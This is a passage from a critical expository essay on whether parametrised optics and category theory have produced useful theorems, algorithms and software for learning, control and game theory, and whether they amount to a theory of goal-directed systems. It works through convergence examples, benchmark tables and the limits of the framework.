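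| 0.5 | 0 | p reaches 0 in one step |
| 1 | −1 | p alternates between −1 and 1 forever |
| 1.1 | −1.2 | p goes to −1.2, 1.44, −1.73 and so on without limit |

The string diagram is the same in all five rows because only the optimiser's step size changes. Fong and colleagues prove their theorem for every positive step size, including 0.1 and 1.1. The functor correctly describes a single step in both cases, but training fails at 1.1.

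### What engineers and learning theorists ask

A control engineer would ask whether the process is stable, meaning that small disturbances stay small, and how much noise it can tolerate. A learning theorist would ask how fast it converges and how many examples it needs to reach a given accuracy (its sample complexity).

Suppose the learner estimates each slope from one random example, and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. With a step size of 0.1, p eventually fluctuates around 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.17. A step size of 0.01 reduces this to 0.05, but the learner then needs about 114 examples instead of 11 to shrink its initial error tenfold. Choosing a step size therefore means trading speed against noise, and the wiring diagram doesn't show which step size to choose.

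Fong and colleagues, who founded the approach, hope that an update will bring a learner's output closer to the target, but they don't require this, which they say is "certainly not always true in practice". They also don't require a learner to converge to the right function after enough examples. Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto do discuss convergence for value iteration, where there is a standard argument.

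### Why value iteration converges

We measure the distance between two value functions by their largest difference at any state. If two value functions differ by at most d, then after one Bellman update, r + γV(s′), they differ by at most γd, because the rewards cancel and averaging over next states cannot increase the largest difference. When γ < 1, the update is therefore a contraction, which is a function that scales every distance by at most some fixed factor below 1.

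By the Banach fixed point theorem, a contraction on a complete metric space has exactly one fixed point, and applying the contraction repeatedly converges to it from any starting point. In a complete space, every sequence whose members bunch together ever more closely has a limit. In the two-state chain above, the discount factor was 0.5 and the true values were 1 and 2. If the estimates start at zero, the largest error falls from 2 to 1, then 0.5, then 0.25. With a discount factor of 0.99, each update might remove only 1 per cent of the error, so a tenfold reduction could take 230 updates.

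The argument still holds when we choose the best action, because if several numbers each change by at most d, the largest of them also changes by at most d. Value iteration is therefore a contraction even though policy improvement is not an optic.

This rate of convergence also composes. Suppose a lens's put function never magnifies a difference in feedback by more than a factor K. If we attach the lens in front of two costates that differ by at most d, the results differ by at most Kd. For two lenses in sequence, the factors multiply. The factor for the Bellman optic is the discount factor γ, so when γ is 0.9, ten copies in sequence leave at most 35 per cent of any error in the final value estimate.

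Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto would prefer to build distances into the theory, with finite sets as the forward objects and complete metric spaces as the backward ones, but they leave the details for future work.

Even then, the argument would cover only updates that use known probabilities and change the whole value function at once. Q-learning uses random samples, and with a constant learning rate its estimates can keep fluctuating, like p above. The standard convergence theorems require the learner to keep trying every action in every state, and its learning rates to shrink on a suitable schedule. Both conditions concern the whole run, so we can't check them from the lens for one update.

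### Convergence proofs in categorical form

Feys and colleagues based their proof about policy improvement on a rule called contraction coinduction. Let F be an order-preserving contraction with fixed point x*. If x ≤ F(x), then x ≤ x*, because applying F repeatedly to x gives a sequence that never decreases and converges to x*.

For example, always staying in state 1 was worth 0.8, and state 2 was worth 2. If the agent goes once and we use the old values from then on, it gets 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is more than 0.8. By the rule, always going is therefore worth at least 0.8 in state 1, and we can conclude this without computing its actual value, which is 1.

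A more general rule, metric coinduction, covers other properties. If a closed property holds at some starting point and F preserves it, then it holds at the fixed point. A property is closed if the limit of any convergent sequence of points with the property also has it. "Less than 1" is not closed. The estimates for state 1 in the chain are 0, 0, 0.5, 0.75 and so on, all less than 1, but their limit is 1. The rule is equivalent to saying that a certain coalgebra is final, which is a standard kind of universal property in category theory.

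In *CertRL*, Vajjha, Shinnar and colleagues (2020) used both rules in a proof written in Coq, a program that verifies every step of a formal proof. They were concerned that existing methods for safe reinforcement learning assumed that the learning algorithm was implemented correctly. Following Feys and colleagues closely, they proved that value iteration and policy iteration converge to the best policy that stays the same at every time step, for any decision process with finitely many states and actions. They also proved a version for a fixed number of steps, in which the policy may change from step to step.

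Category theory shortened the work in two places. Coinduction replaced detailed arguments about limits, and the composition of Markov kernels replaced matrix multiplication. Composing a kernel with itself gives the probability of getting from one state to another in two steps, summed over every state in between.

Vajjha and colleagues use as their test case a turtle on a five-by-five grid. The turtle moves in the chosen direction three quarters of the time and in the opposite direction otherwise. Once they had shown that the grid is a decision process, all their theorems applied to it. For example, policy iteration must stop because no round makes the policy worse and there are only finitely many policies. But four moves on 25 squares allow about 10¹⁵ policies, so this argument alone gives a useless bound on the running time, and the contraction argument gives a far better one.

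CertRL is good evidence that categorical methods can handle convergence, but it uses no optics. It also assumes known probabilities, so it does not address sample complexity.

The Bellman equation by itself does not guarantee convergence either. A state that leads back to itself with reward 0 and no discounting meets the conditions that Rosas and colleagues give for the equation. For this state, the equation is V = V, which every number satisfies. An initial guess of 7 therefore stays at 7 after every update, although the true value is 0.

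### Energy, momentum and step size

Engineers often prove stability by finding a quantity, such as energy, that can only decrease. In 2024, Capucci, Lynch and Spivak made energy part of the categorical description in their work on open energy-driven systems. Spivak recounts that they noticed mechanics and gradient descent both contain a "reaction", which turns the slope of an energy into a rate of change. Their functors translate a system with an energy and a reaction into a differential equation, and then into a machine that runs in continuous time.

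In continuous time, the learner at the start of this section obeys dp/dt = −2ηp, so its parameter shrinks smoothly to 0 for every positive η, including 1.1. Energy also gives a kind of stability that composes, because if we join parts by adding their energies, and each part moves down the slope of the total, the total never rises. This guarantee fails when the parts work against each other. In Spivak's example, two species share one energy but react to it with opposite signs, which gives the Lotka–Volterra equations for predators and prey. Their populations typically rise and fall in cycles. Adversarial networks also react to a shared energy with opposite signs.

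Spivak's 2026 framework uses discrete steps. He proves that where it overlaps with the earlier framework, both start from the same data. The earlier framework treats the computed change as a velocity, while Spivak's adds it to the current value as a single step. With η = 1.1, the same data therefore lead to decay in the earlier framework and growth in Spivak's.

As the first section described, Spivak can run the same diagram with or without a stored momentum, and he calls each choice an integrator. We compare them on the energy q², where q is a position. Without momentum, each step subtracts a × 2q from q, where a is the strength of the response and 2q is the slope of the energy. With a momentum ξ, each step adds aξ to q, then subtracts the slope at the new q from ξ. Both runs below start at q = 1, and the run with momentum starts at ξ = 0.

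| Response a | Position only | Position and momentum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1, 0.8, 0.64, 0.51, 0.41 | 1, 1, 0.8, 0.44, −0.01 |
| 1.1 | 1, −1.2, 1.44, −1.73, 2.07 | 1, 1, −1.2, −0.76, 1.35 |
| 2.1 | 1, −3.2, 10.2, −32.8, 105 | 1, 1, −3.2, 6.04, −10.1 |

In the first row, the position settles under the first integrator and oscillates forever under the second. In the second row, it grows without limit under the first integrator but stays bounded under the second. In the last row, both runs diverge.

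For the version with momentum, Spivak proves that every step exactly preserves the symplectic pairing if the system is closed, its energy is quadratic, and its response is constant and symmetric. With one position and one momentum, this means that a step may move and stretch a region of possible states but never changes its area. The result holds in all three rows, including the one that diverges, so it does not guarantee stability. A region can keep its area while stretching without limit in one direction and shrinking in another.

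Spivak points out that the discrete steps need not conserve energy either. When a is 0.1, the total energy in the example takes the successive values 1, 1.2, 1.29, 1.20 and 1.00. Spivak also defines a damping term that removes a fixed fraction of the momentum at each step, but does not use it further or derive a rate from it.

Newton's method, which sets the response to the inverse of the energy's second derivative, also fits the framework. For p² this is 1/2, which gives the row of the first table where p reaches 0 in one step. But the speed depends on how we divide the system. Take the energy x² + xy + y², starting from (1, 1). Newton's method for the whole system reaches the minimum at (0, 0) in one step. If x and y are separate parts, each with a response of 1/2, the first two steps lead to (−0.5, −0.5) and (0.25, 0.25), so the distance to the minimum only halves each time. Spivak's rule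 for combining parts places their responses side by side, which omits the effect of the xy term on the second derivative.

The framework supplies the combined update but no rate of convergence for it.

### Approximate games and distances between systems

Another approach is to measure how far a system is from ideal and track the error through composition. *A Category Theoretic Approach to Compositional Approximation in Game Theory* (Ghani, 2025) does this for players' choices. A choice is acceptable with tolerance ε if some change of at most ε to each payoff would make it exactly acceptable.

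In an earlier example, a shop owner could earn 90, 80 or 60 by charging 9, 10 or 11. With a tolerance of 5, a maximiser may charge 10, because lowering the 90 by 5 and raising the 80 by 5 makes both 85. The loss of 10 is twice the tolerance, which Ghani proves is the most it can be.

Ghani's main result is that when players choose side by side, approximating the whole game gives the same solutions as approximating each player's problem separately. The result assumes that equality between choices is decidable, as it is for finite sets. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a cooperator facing another cooperator earns 3 and could earn 5 by defecting. With a tolerance of 1, we can change both numbers to 4, and we can do this for both players at once because their payoffs are separate entries in the table. Mutual cooperation is then an approximate equilibrium. The tolerance does not grow with the number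 of players, partly because Ghani measures the distance between two lists of payoffs by the largest difference rather than the sum of the differences.

For games in sequence, every approximate solution of the whole still gives approximate solutions of the parts. Ghani thinks the converse is unlikely, because a small change to the first game's payoffs may not correspond to any small change at the end of the sequence. Ghani also says that replacing parts of a sequence can increase the distance between the whole games, but only by a bounded amount. The paper does not include the proof.

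Sequences also require every lens to be "short", meaning that its backward pass never magnifies differences in feedback. The Bellman optic is short because its factor is at most 1, but a network layer that multiplies by 3 also triples the feedback, so it isn't short. Ghani hopes to extend the theory to backpropagation, but it currently excludes many ordinary layers. We could drop the restriction and keep track of the factors, as we did for value iteration, but the bounds might become useless, since ten layers that each multiply by 3 would multiply an error by 59,049.

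One can also define distances between the states of a coalgebra. For a decision process without choices, the distance between two states might be the difference in their immediate rewards plus γ times the distance between the states that follow. Suppose γ is 0.5 and each of two states leads back to itself, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 1.1. Their distance d satisfies d = 0.1 + 0.5d, so d = 0.2, which is also the difference between their long-run values of 2 and 2.2.

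Ghani suggests treating decision processes like games, so that a policy counts as approximately optimal if it is exactly optimal for slightly different rewards. By the contraction argument, changing every reward by at most ε changes long-run values by at most ε/(1 − γ), so the same tolerance in rewards allows values to change by up to 2ε when γ is 0.5 but 100ε when γ is 0.99.

All these bounds limit how wrong an answer can be. They don't show whether players or learners will find the answer, or how long they will take.

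### Two stable parts in an unstable loop

Stability is harder to compose than tolerance because, in a loop, each part's output comes back to it through the other part. Suppose two shops sometimes sell below their normal prices. Each day, a shop's discount is half its own discount from the day before plus k times its rival's. If the rival always charges the normal price, the shop's discount halves every day, so each shop is stable by itself.

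If both shops react to each other and start with discounts of 1, each discount is multiplied by 0.5 + k every day. When k is 0.4, the discounts shrink by 10 per cent a day. When k is 0.6, they grow by 10 per cent a day in a price war, although the shops and the wiring are otherwise the same.

Control engineers can predict this with the small-gain condition. A system's gain is the largest factor by which it can magnify a signal. If a rival keeps its discount at 1, a shop's own discount approaches k + 0.5k + 0.25k + …, or 2k, so its gain is 2k. The loop is stable if the product of the two gains is less than 1. With k = 0.4 the product is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and with k = 0.6 it is 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44. The small-gain condition is the contraction argument again, applied to a shop's whole history of discounts instead of a value function.

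The condition is compositional, since it needs only one number from each part. But it can reject stable loops, because the gains measure only the size of each reaction, not its direction. Suppose k is 0.6, but one of the shops raises its price when its rival offers a discount. The gains are still 1.2, so the condition fails, yet the deviations from normal prices shrink by about 22 per cent a day.

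Myers's method of combining tables of steady states does not distinguish k = 0.4 from k = 0.6. For both values, the loop has exactly one steady state, in which both shops charge their normal prices. The method finds this state, but prices return to it after a disturbance for only one of the two values.

### Are composition and analysis separate jobs?

A supporter of the programme could reply that diagrams are for building systems, which people can then analyse with ordinary mathematics. There is a good case for this, because the backpropagation functor is exact, so every known theorem about gradient descent still applies to the composite learner. In the example of p², once we have the update, we can find which step sizes work with one line of algebra.

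But we then have to analyse the whole system again whenever we change a part. Take a two-layer network whose layers multiply by p and q, with an input of 1, half the squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.1. If we freeze q and train only p, each step multiplies the distance between p and its best value by a factor of 1 − 0.1q². When q = 1, the factor is 0.9 and training converges. If we replace the second layer with one where q = 5, the factor is −1.5 and training diverges. The first layer's update rule has not changed, and the functor still composes the two layers correctly. Repeating the analysis is easy for two layers, but a compositional theory is supposed to save us that work when there are many.

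Analysis can also affect the choice of category. Ghani originally meant to measure how close a choice is to the best choice, but switched to comparing payoffs because the mathematics worked better. A natural definition of maps between games would have stopped approximation from being a functor, so Ghani reversed the direction of one condition. The restriction to short lenses came from the same need. Optics over complete metric spaces would also change the category's objects, since every set of feedback values would need a distance.

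## What the unification has produced: theorems, algorithms and software

Even without an analysis of speed or stability, parametrised optics could give specialists new theorems, algorithms or software. The results so far differ in how much they offer someone with no interest in category theory. From least to most, they are:

- restatements of known facts, such as the functor theorem for ordinary networks, which gives the same weights as any machine-learning library
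- new theorems within category theory, such as Capucci and Myers's proof that Para is symmetric monoidal, or much of Spivak's 2026 framework
- results carried from one field to another
- new algorithms
- measured improvements on methods that specialists already use

This is not a ranking by difficulty, and one piece of work may belong at several levels.

### Training a circuit instead of a network

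Engineers sometimes convert a trained neural network into a circuit of logic gates, which is cheaper to run. Wilson and Zanasi (2021), in *Reverse Derivative Ascent*, train the circuit directly. Its parameters θ are bits, so they can't move by small steps. The method works modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0, so that addition is the XOR gate and multiplication is the AND gate. For an input x with correct output y, one step is

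δ = f(θ, x) + y

θ′ = θ + (the parameter part of R[f](θ, x, δ))

where R is the reverse derivative. For a circuit with one output, δ is 1 when the prediction is wrong. The step then flips every parameter bit that would have changed the output if flipped alone.

This update step can overshoot. Suppose the circuit ignores its input and computes θ₁ + θ₂, both bits are 0, and the target is 1. Flipping either bit would correct the output, so the step flips both, which leaves the output at 0. The next step flips them back, and the circuit never learns. Wilson and Zanasi point out that their method has no learning rate to prevent overshooting and no explicit loss function to help determine when it converges.

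They tested it on two standard datasets. The first has 150 irises of three species, with four measurements each. They rounded every measurement to "high" or "low", which leaves 16 possible patterns. The circuit was a lookup table with one bit per pattern. It classified 98.0 per cent of flowers correctly with two species and 73.3 per cent with all three, because the rounding makes two of the species hard to separate. For a lookup table, the training step amounts to storing the latest label seen for each pattern, so this is a weak test of the derivative.

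The second dataset, MNIST, consists of handwritten digits. Wilson and Zanasi used only the 0s and 1s, and reduced each image's 784 pixels to black or white. Their circuit learns a mask that resembles an average 0, and classifies an image as a 1 if it overlaps less than a quarter of the mask. It was correct 99.2 per cent of the time. An earlier method had reached 99.13 per cent on all ten digits, which is a much harder problem.

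The categorical part of the work is a method for building a circuit's derivative from the derivatives of its gates. The result is about the same size as the original circuit, whereas the brute-force method has to run the circuit one more time than it has parameters. But the digit experiment used brute force, because of a problem with the axioms. In a Boolean circuit, x AND x (that is, x²) equals x, but modulo 2 the derivative of x² is 2x = 0, while the derivative of x is 1. The axioms therefore hold only if x AND x and x are treated as different circuits. Wilson and Zanasi avoid the problem by never letting both inputs of an AND gate depend on the same input to the circuit. Every circuit has an equivalent that meets this condition, but joining two such circuits can break it, and their software could not yet restore it.

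Reverse derivative ascent is a new algorithm that its inventors arrived at through the axioms. The experiments show that it can learn something, but not that it improves on existing ways of producing circuits.

### A library built from lenses

Cruttwell and colleagues wrote a Python library in which every component is a lens. A programmer supplies the forward and backward maps of a few basic components and joins these components with an operator. The model, optimiser, loss and learning rate are separate arguments to the function that makes a training step.

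To check the library, they used it to build a model for MNIST, built the same model in Keras, a widely used framework, and got comparable accuracy. The functor theorem predicts this, since both programs compute the same gradients. The test is therefore evidence that the code is correct, not that it trains better models. On the scale above, the library is a restatement in working software. *Towards a Categorical Foundation of Deep Learning* cites this test as the empirical evidence for the lens framework. It also presents the library as valuable because it makes generalisations visible as small changes to existing lenses.

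### Games in software

The Open Game Engine extends the programming language Haskell with a notation for building games out of smaller ones. It checks for equilibrium and returns a record of each decision, including the move, its payoff, the best available move and what the player could see.

The CyberCat Institute's *a software engine for game theoretic modelling part 2* (2022) applies the engine to a simplified version of the protocol behind the Ethereum blockchain. In each episode, a proposer may add a block to the chain, and two validators vote on which block is the latest legitimate one. They are paid in the next episode if their choices lie on the path with the most votes. The engine confirmed that honest play is an equilibrium.

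The analysts then supposed that the previous proposer had deliberately sent a block late, so that it competed with an honest one when neither had any votes. If both validators vote for the honest block, neither gains by switching, but the same is true if both vote for the attacker's. If each picks at random, their votes may conflict and earn nothing, so picking at random is not an equilibrium.

Researchers had already described this attack, and the study did not test whether a proposer would gain by delaying. Open games have no notion of time, and the engine can't easily represent players who choose when to act, so the analysts put the late block in by hand. The CyberCat Institute claims a different benefit, that models are quick to change. For instance, a new payment rule for validators requires an edit in only one place. This is plausible, but the study doesn't measure it.

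According to *Bayesian open games*, by Bolt, Hedges and Zahn, the original open games could not express many economic models, including those with random events or with players who lack information about the game. Sealed-bid auctions typically have both, so modelling them required more theory. The paper extends open games with new category theory to handle such models, and the engine uses this extension for most serious modelling. The CyberCat Institute's *Open Game Engine* page lists token auctions and financial contracts among the applications under development, with a grant from the Ethereum Foundation. Frey (2023) published Haskell code for a set of governance examples, and UKRI's *A compositional approach to game-theoretic economic modelling* records that a company, 20squares, sells this kind of modelling to blockchain projects. People evidently find the software usable, but these uses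 don't show how it compares with other tools.

The most substantial finding made with the engine concerns firms' pricing algorithms, which economists worry could learn to keep prices high without any agreement between the firms. Earlier studies had evaluated such algorithms in the environment where they were trained. In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) asked whether the collusion carries over from training to a market. They applied Q-learning to a repeated game in which firms compete on price, and found that collusion carries over poorly because the algorithms overfit, adapting too closely to the rivals they trained with. Restricting the strategies an algorithm can use reduces overfitting and can make collusion robust.

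That result takes an idea from machine learning, where researchers have long tested their systems on data not used in training. The idea has nothing to do with optics. The engine represented the market, and a standard Python library did the learning. According to the CyberCat Institute, the engine's developers first used it for dynamic programming in 2019, when nobody had a theory of why this was possible. Later papers on parametrised optics and value iteration explained it.

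### Changing how rewards add up

*Recursive Reward Aggregation* replaces the sum r + γv in the Bellman optic's backward pass with any update that takes in one reward at a time, and lets that pass carry more than one number. To compute an average, the pass carries a count and a total. If the rewards are 2, 4 and 9, it starts from (0, 0) and produces (1, 9), (2, 13) and (3, 15), and a final step divides 15 by 3 to get 5. The same method can compute the maximum, the minimum, the variance and the Sharpe ratio, which investors use to compare returns with their volatility.

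The usual reinforcement learning algorithms need only a new Bellman operator to maximise something other than the usual sum of rewards. In a simulated moon landing, agents that maximised their worst reward descended cautiously, while those that maximised their best reward flew erratically. Agents trained on the sum of rewards minus their variance stayed in the air until the mission ended, because landing brings a large reward and crashing a large penalty, and either would raise the variance.

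The last experiment is a portfolio problem whose goal is a high Sharpe ratio in a test period. The figures are averages and standard deviations over five runs.

| Method | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|
| DiffSharpe | 0.29 ± 1.22 |
| NCMDP | 0.48 ± 0.79 |
| Recursive aggregation | 1.12 ± 0.92 |

The new method's average is more than twice that of the better alternative, but the runs vary widely. If we treat them as independent, the difference of 0.64 is only about 1.2 times its standard error, so five more runs could easily shrink or reverse it.

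This work has the best claim to be an improvement that optics helped to produce. It credits Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto with studying the recursive structure of discounted rewards, and Gavranović with inspiring its diagrams. However, its main technique, a rule for merging two recursive functions into one, comes from functional programming. Other researchers had already handled several of the special cases, including the maximum, the minimum and the Sharpe ratio. The new contributions are a general recipe that covers them all and conditions under which the generalised Bellman equation has a unique solution.

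### Deriving the architecture from the task

In 2024 Gavranović and several co-authors, some of them at the company Symbolica, published the position paper *Categorical Deep Learning*. They wanted one theory to cover both the constraints a network should satisfy and the way it is built, and they showed how to recover known designs such as recurrent networks. They hoped researchers could eventually derive an architecture from a description of the task.

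In *Functorial Neural Architectures from Higher Inductive Types*, Sargsyan (2026) judged that building such an architecture still took "ad hoc engineering" and offered a procedure that turns a formal description of a space into a network that draws loops on it. For example, if two circles, A and B, touch at a point, the word "abb" means "go round A once, then B twice". The procedure makes one small network for each letter and joins their outputs end to end. Decoding a long word therefore gives the same loop as decoding its pieces and joining the results, so the decoder is a functor whatever its weights are.

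Sargsyan trained several networks on words of one or two letters and tested them on words of up to ten. The errors below are per letter, for ten-letter words, averaged over three runs.

| Space | Best derived network | Best alternative | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torus | 0.77 | 1.54 | 2.0 |
| Two touching circles | 0.054 | 0.297 | 5.5 |
| Klein bottle | 0.82 | 1.76 | 2.1 |

On the touching circles, the derived network drew on the correct circle for every letter, while a transformer did so for 14 per cent. The Klein bottle has a rule relating its two loops, because going round one reverses the direction of the other. A network with an extra component for this rule had an error of 0.82 on words where the rule matters, compared with 1.52 for a network without it. The two networks did about equally well on other words.

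These are measured improvements with large margins, but the task suits the method, because the correct answer is a series of loops joined end to end and the winning network builds its output the same way. A programmer who knew this could have written the same network without category theory. The error per letter was also predicted not to depend on the length of the word, but on the touching circles it rose from 0.002 for two letters to 0.054 for ten.

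Sargsyan also proves, with a computer-checked version, that a network using softmax attention can't exactly meet two conditions: joining the outputs for parts of a word, and giving identical outputs for words that the task treats as equivalent. The derived networks meet a weaker version of the second condition, in which equivalent words need only give loops that can be deformed into each other. The theorem therefore shows a smaller difference between the two designs than it first appears to. It concerns parametrised maps and doesn't involve a backward pass, so it uses Para but not optics.

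Li and colleagues, working with the AI model Claude Opus 5.5, wrote an atlas that classifies 382 fine-tuning methods from 138 papers. They treat each method as a map from a small set of trainable parameters into the weights of a trained network. The atlas records 403 cases in which one method can reproduce another and 485 in which something prevents it.

One of its theorems concerns LoRA, whose correction to the weights has rank at most r. Some versions start from a nonzero correction and subtract it from the frozen weights so that the network is unchanged at first. The total change is then a difference of two matrices of rank at most r, so its rank is at most 2r. With r = 8, the method cannot reach a change of rank 17 from any starting point. The result is useful, but Li and colleagues call it elementary and note that existing software already relies on the bound.

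Under the heading "Where the category theory earns its keep", they list seven places, including the precise definition of one method simulating another. They attribute the rest to algebraic geometry, the theory of symmetry, and differential equations. For methods that act only on the weights, they call Para "bookkeeping". In one of the seven places, they use lenses to show that GaLore, a method that compresses gradients to save memory, is equivalent to a form of LoRA under certain conditions, which another group had proved in 2025.

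The atlas contains new theorems about methods in current use, for example about which starting points for LoRA are equivalent. Most of its well-known practical identities are restatements, and Li and colleagues credit them to the people who found them.

### A comparison from model checking

Category theory has produced a clearer gain in speed in the related field of model checking. Model checkers are programs that verify systems, for instance by computing the highest probability that a decision process reaches an error state. Very large processes don't fit in memory. In *Compositional Value Iteration with Pareto Caching*, Watanabe, van der Vegt and colleagues (2024) describe such processes as string diagrams of smaller ones, each with entrances and exits.

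How to act inside a component depends on what its exits lead to. In one of their examples, a component has two exits. One plan reaches them with probabilities 0.2 and 0.7, and another with probabilities 0.6 and 0.2. If the target can be reached from the exits with probabilities 0.8 and 0.3, the plans succeed with these probabilities:

0.2 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.37

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.54

The second plan is better. If the exits were worth 0.2 and 0.7, the plans would score 0.53 and 0.26, and the first would be better.

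The algorithm estimates the values of a component's exits from the rest of the diagram, then solves the component for those values and stores the results. When the same component appears elsewhere with similar exit values, the stored results give upper and lower bounds on the answer. If the bounds are close enough, the algorithm doesn't need to solve the component again.

Watanabe and colleagues ran three versions of the algorithm on one processor core, with limits of 900 seconds and 16 gigabytes. The last column shows the fastest of the three for each model, so the comparison somewhat favors the new method.

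| Model | States | Value iteration on the whole model | Earlier compositional method | Fastest new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rooms250 | 660 million | out of memory | out of memory | 273 s |
| Chains3500 | 37 million | out of memory | 8 s | 8 s |
| Chains100 | 1.1 million | over 900 s | 7 s | 4 s |
| Rooms10 | 1.1 million | 183 s | 8 s | 11 s |
| Birooms100 | 0.85 million | 15 s | over 900 s | 32 s |

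The method solved a model that neither of the others could load. On Birooms100, where paths run in both directions, ordinary value iteration was about twice as fast. The benchmarks are synthetic and come from the earlier compositional work, and the cache often took more time than it saved. Watanabe and colleagues have not proved that the algorithm always stops. Even so, this is a measured improvement on a problem specialists care about, with software they use.

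Optics played no part in Watanabe and colleagues' algorithm, and they cite open games only as another use of string diagrams. Exit values travel backwards through the diagram much as a value function travels through the Bellman optic. But a component here receives the values of all its exits at once, which makes it possible to find the best plan. A single optic doesn't allow this. The diagrams deserve only part of the credit for the algorithm. Watanabe and colleagues say that without the cache and the new stopping rules, it resembles a basic form of an older method that also solves a process piece by piece. The theory behind the cache comes from work on problems with several objectives.

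### The argument over usefulness

A sceptic can point out that backpropagation, Adam, Q-learning and value iteration all existed before anyone described them with optics. The attack on the staking protocol and the link between GaLore and LoRA were also already known. Even the Open Game Engine was doing dynamic programming before the theory could explain it. The methods with measured gains either use no optics or owe much of their success to something else. On this view, a researcher who wants a better algorithm would do better to study the problem itself than category theory.

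Supporters have several replies, and the most modest is the easiest to defend. In the CyberCat Institute's account of applied category theory, the subject brings compositionality to a new domain "and then exits the picture". The economics, statistics and fast code come from elsewhere. If that is right, we shouldn't expect a finished pricing system to look categorical. But the claim then becomes hard to test, because ordinary software engineering also produces modular code.

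The shared vocabulary has led to some small successes of the sort the unification was meant to bring. Once strategies and weights both entered through a parameter port, it was natural to attach an optimiser to a game, and the engine's developers did. Hedges's experiment with two competing firms came about in a similar way.

The case for software that is correct by construction is more mixed. With a library of lenses, nobody has to derive the backward pass of a new network by hand, but ordinary automatic differentiation removes that source of mistakes too. Composition also can't catch an error in a basic component. If a programmer supplies the wrong derivative for one function, every network that contains the function will have the same mistake. For Boolean circuits, the guarantee can fail even when the parts being joined are correct.

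Supporters also ask for patience. Optics and the ZX-calculus both began as theory and found practical uses later, so a long delay does not prove failure. But people remember the abstractions that eventually became useful, so these examples are a biased sample and do not show how many others never did.

A fair test would solve the same practical problem with and without the categorical tools. The closest thing to one is a ticket-pricing pilot that the CyberCat Institute described in June 2025, after six months' work with a major airline. The institute expects its compositional model to do better than traditional ones because connecting flights link the markets for different routes. The model can learn the best response to a competitor's fixed pricing policy, which has strong convergence guarantees, or train both policies at once, which has few. The institute's account includes no results.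 Higher revenue than under the airline's existing system would be a measured improvement, but crediting it to optics would also require a comparison with the same market model built in ordinary code.

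## Whether parametrised optics give a general theory of goal-directed systems

Parametrised optics might be valuable even without improving software if they explained what thermostats, learners and players have in common as systems that pursue goals. Capucci and colleagues come close to claiming that they do in the 2021 paper. They describe open systems with "a control on the forward direction and an objective on the backwards direction". They write that wherever optics appear, there is generally a parameter, an objective, and a system whose goal is to find the parameter that optimises the objective.

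### The strong claim and its footnote

The operation that attaches a parameter to a system is an action, the same kind of rule that combines a residual with an output. Capucci and colleagues say this operation represents "agency being exerted on systems". The optics that can attach to the parameter port then form a category of agents. Capucci and Gavranović later gave the same reason for studying actions in general, citing "their effectiveness in capturing the idea of 'agency' in categories of systems" (quoted in *Thoughts on Mathematical Informatics*, 2025). If this reading is right, the same mathematics applies to every system that a controller steers.

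The footnote to the 2021 passage limits the claim considerably, because it places agency in the model of a system rather than in the system itself. As with the heated room in the first section, a modeller can redraw a system without its agent and leave the system's behaviour unchanged. The parameter port therefore shows where a modeller has put an agent, not whether the system contains one.

### A stream that fits the definition

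For sets and functions, a parametrised lens is any pair of functions of the form

P × X → Y

P × X × Y′ → P′ × X′

In slides for a 2021 talk, Capucci and colleagues require only that the processes they want depend on an external parameter and send responses back to the environment and to the parameter's controller, not that they have a goal.

A stream can also be described as a parametrised optic. Its parameter is the depth p of its bed, its input is the year's rainfall, and its output is the water that reaches the sea. Nothing comes back from the sea. The parameter feedback is the year's erosion, say 1 centimetre for each unit of rain. To the parameter port we attach the lens that supplies the current depth and then adds whatever change comes back. This is the same optimiser that trained the two-layer network, so the stream has the same diagram as a learner with one weight. With 10 units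 of rain a year, a bed 2 metres deep deepens to 2.1, 2.2 and then 2.3 metres.

We can easily give the stream an objective. Adding 0.1 to its depth p every year is gradient ascent on the function 0.1p, so the stream "maximises" its depth. Any continuous rule for changing a single number is gradient descent on some function, which we can find by integrating the rule. A rule for changing two numbers may not be gradient descent on any function, for example if it moves them round in a circle, but it fits the parameter port just as well.

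So fitting the definition is no evidence that a system has a goal. The argument from resemblance is also weaker, because streams share the form that learners and players have in common.

A supporter can reply that optics could be a good notation for agents without being a test for what counts as one. Differential equations, similarly, are useful for describing planets even though they also describe springs and epidemics. I think most of the programme's results only require optics to be a good notation, and the footnote suggests that its founders would agree.

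However, if the same description fits a stream and a thermostat, it cannot explain the difference between them, and the "general theory of goal-directed systems" becomes a general theory of two-way processes with a parameter.

### What a theory of agency would have to add

A theory of agency would need a test for when a physical system has a goal. Researchers in agent foundations, a branch of AI safety research that studies what agents are, want a theorem that would supply one. According to *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, the theorem would show that if a system steers far-away parts of the world into a small set of their possible states, it very probably contains a model of the world and a search process. Parametrised optics offer no such test, because the modeller decides what counts as the agent before using them.

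The theory should also attribute a single goal to each system. When gradient descent trained the one-weight network, the weight went from 2 to 2.9, 2.99 and 2.999. This fits an error that is lowest at 3, but it fits equally well an error that has the same shape up to 3.5 and falls without limit beyond 4. The two learners behave identically whenever they start at 2, and both are legitimate parametrised optics. *A Phylogeny of Agents* describes a larger case, a firm run entirely by AI systems, which an analyst could treat as a market, a predictive system or a utility maximiser. The firm might count as aligned under one description and misaligned under another.

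Finally, the theory should predict what a system will do in new conditions. If the weight starts at 5, it moves back towards 3 under the first error and grows forever under the other. Once we choose an error, the optic gives a definite prediction for every starting weight, and we can change the environment by changing the costate. But the prediction's accuracy depends on the choice of error, which the observed weights did not settle. Selection relations have the same limitation, since they list in advance what an agent would accept in every context, and any list is allowed.

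### The internal model principle

Other work by category theorists assumes that a controller succeeds and derives properties of the controller from that. This approach goes back to Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 claim that "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". From the 1970s onwards, control theorists developed a related but more rigorous idea, the internal model principle. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) restates this principle and connects it with beliefs.

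In their paper, a system has a set X of states, a set I of inputs and an update function from X × I to X. A map to another system, with states X′ and inputs I′, consists of two functions:

X → X′ (on states)

X × I → I′ (on inputs)

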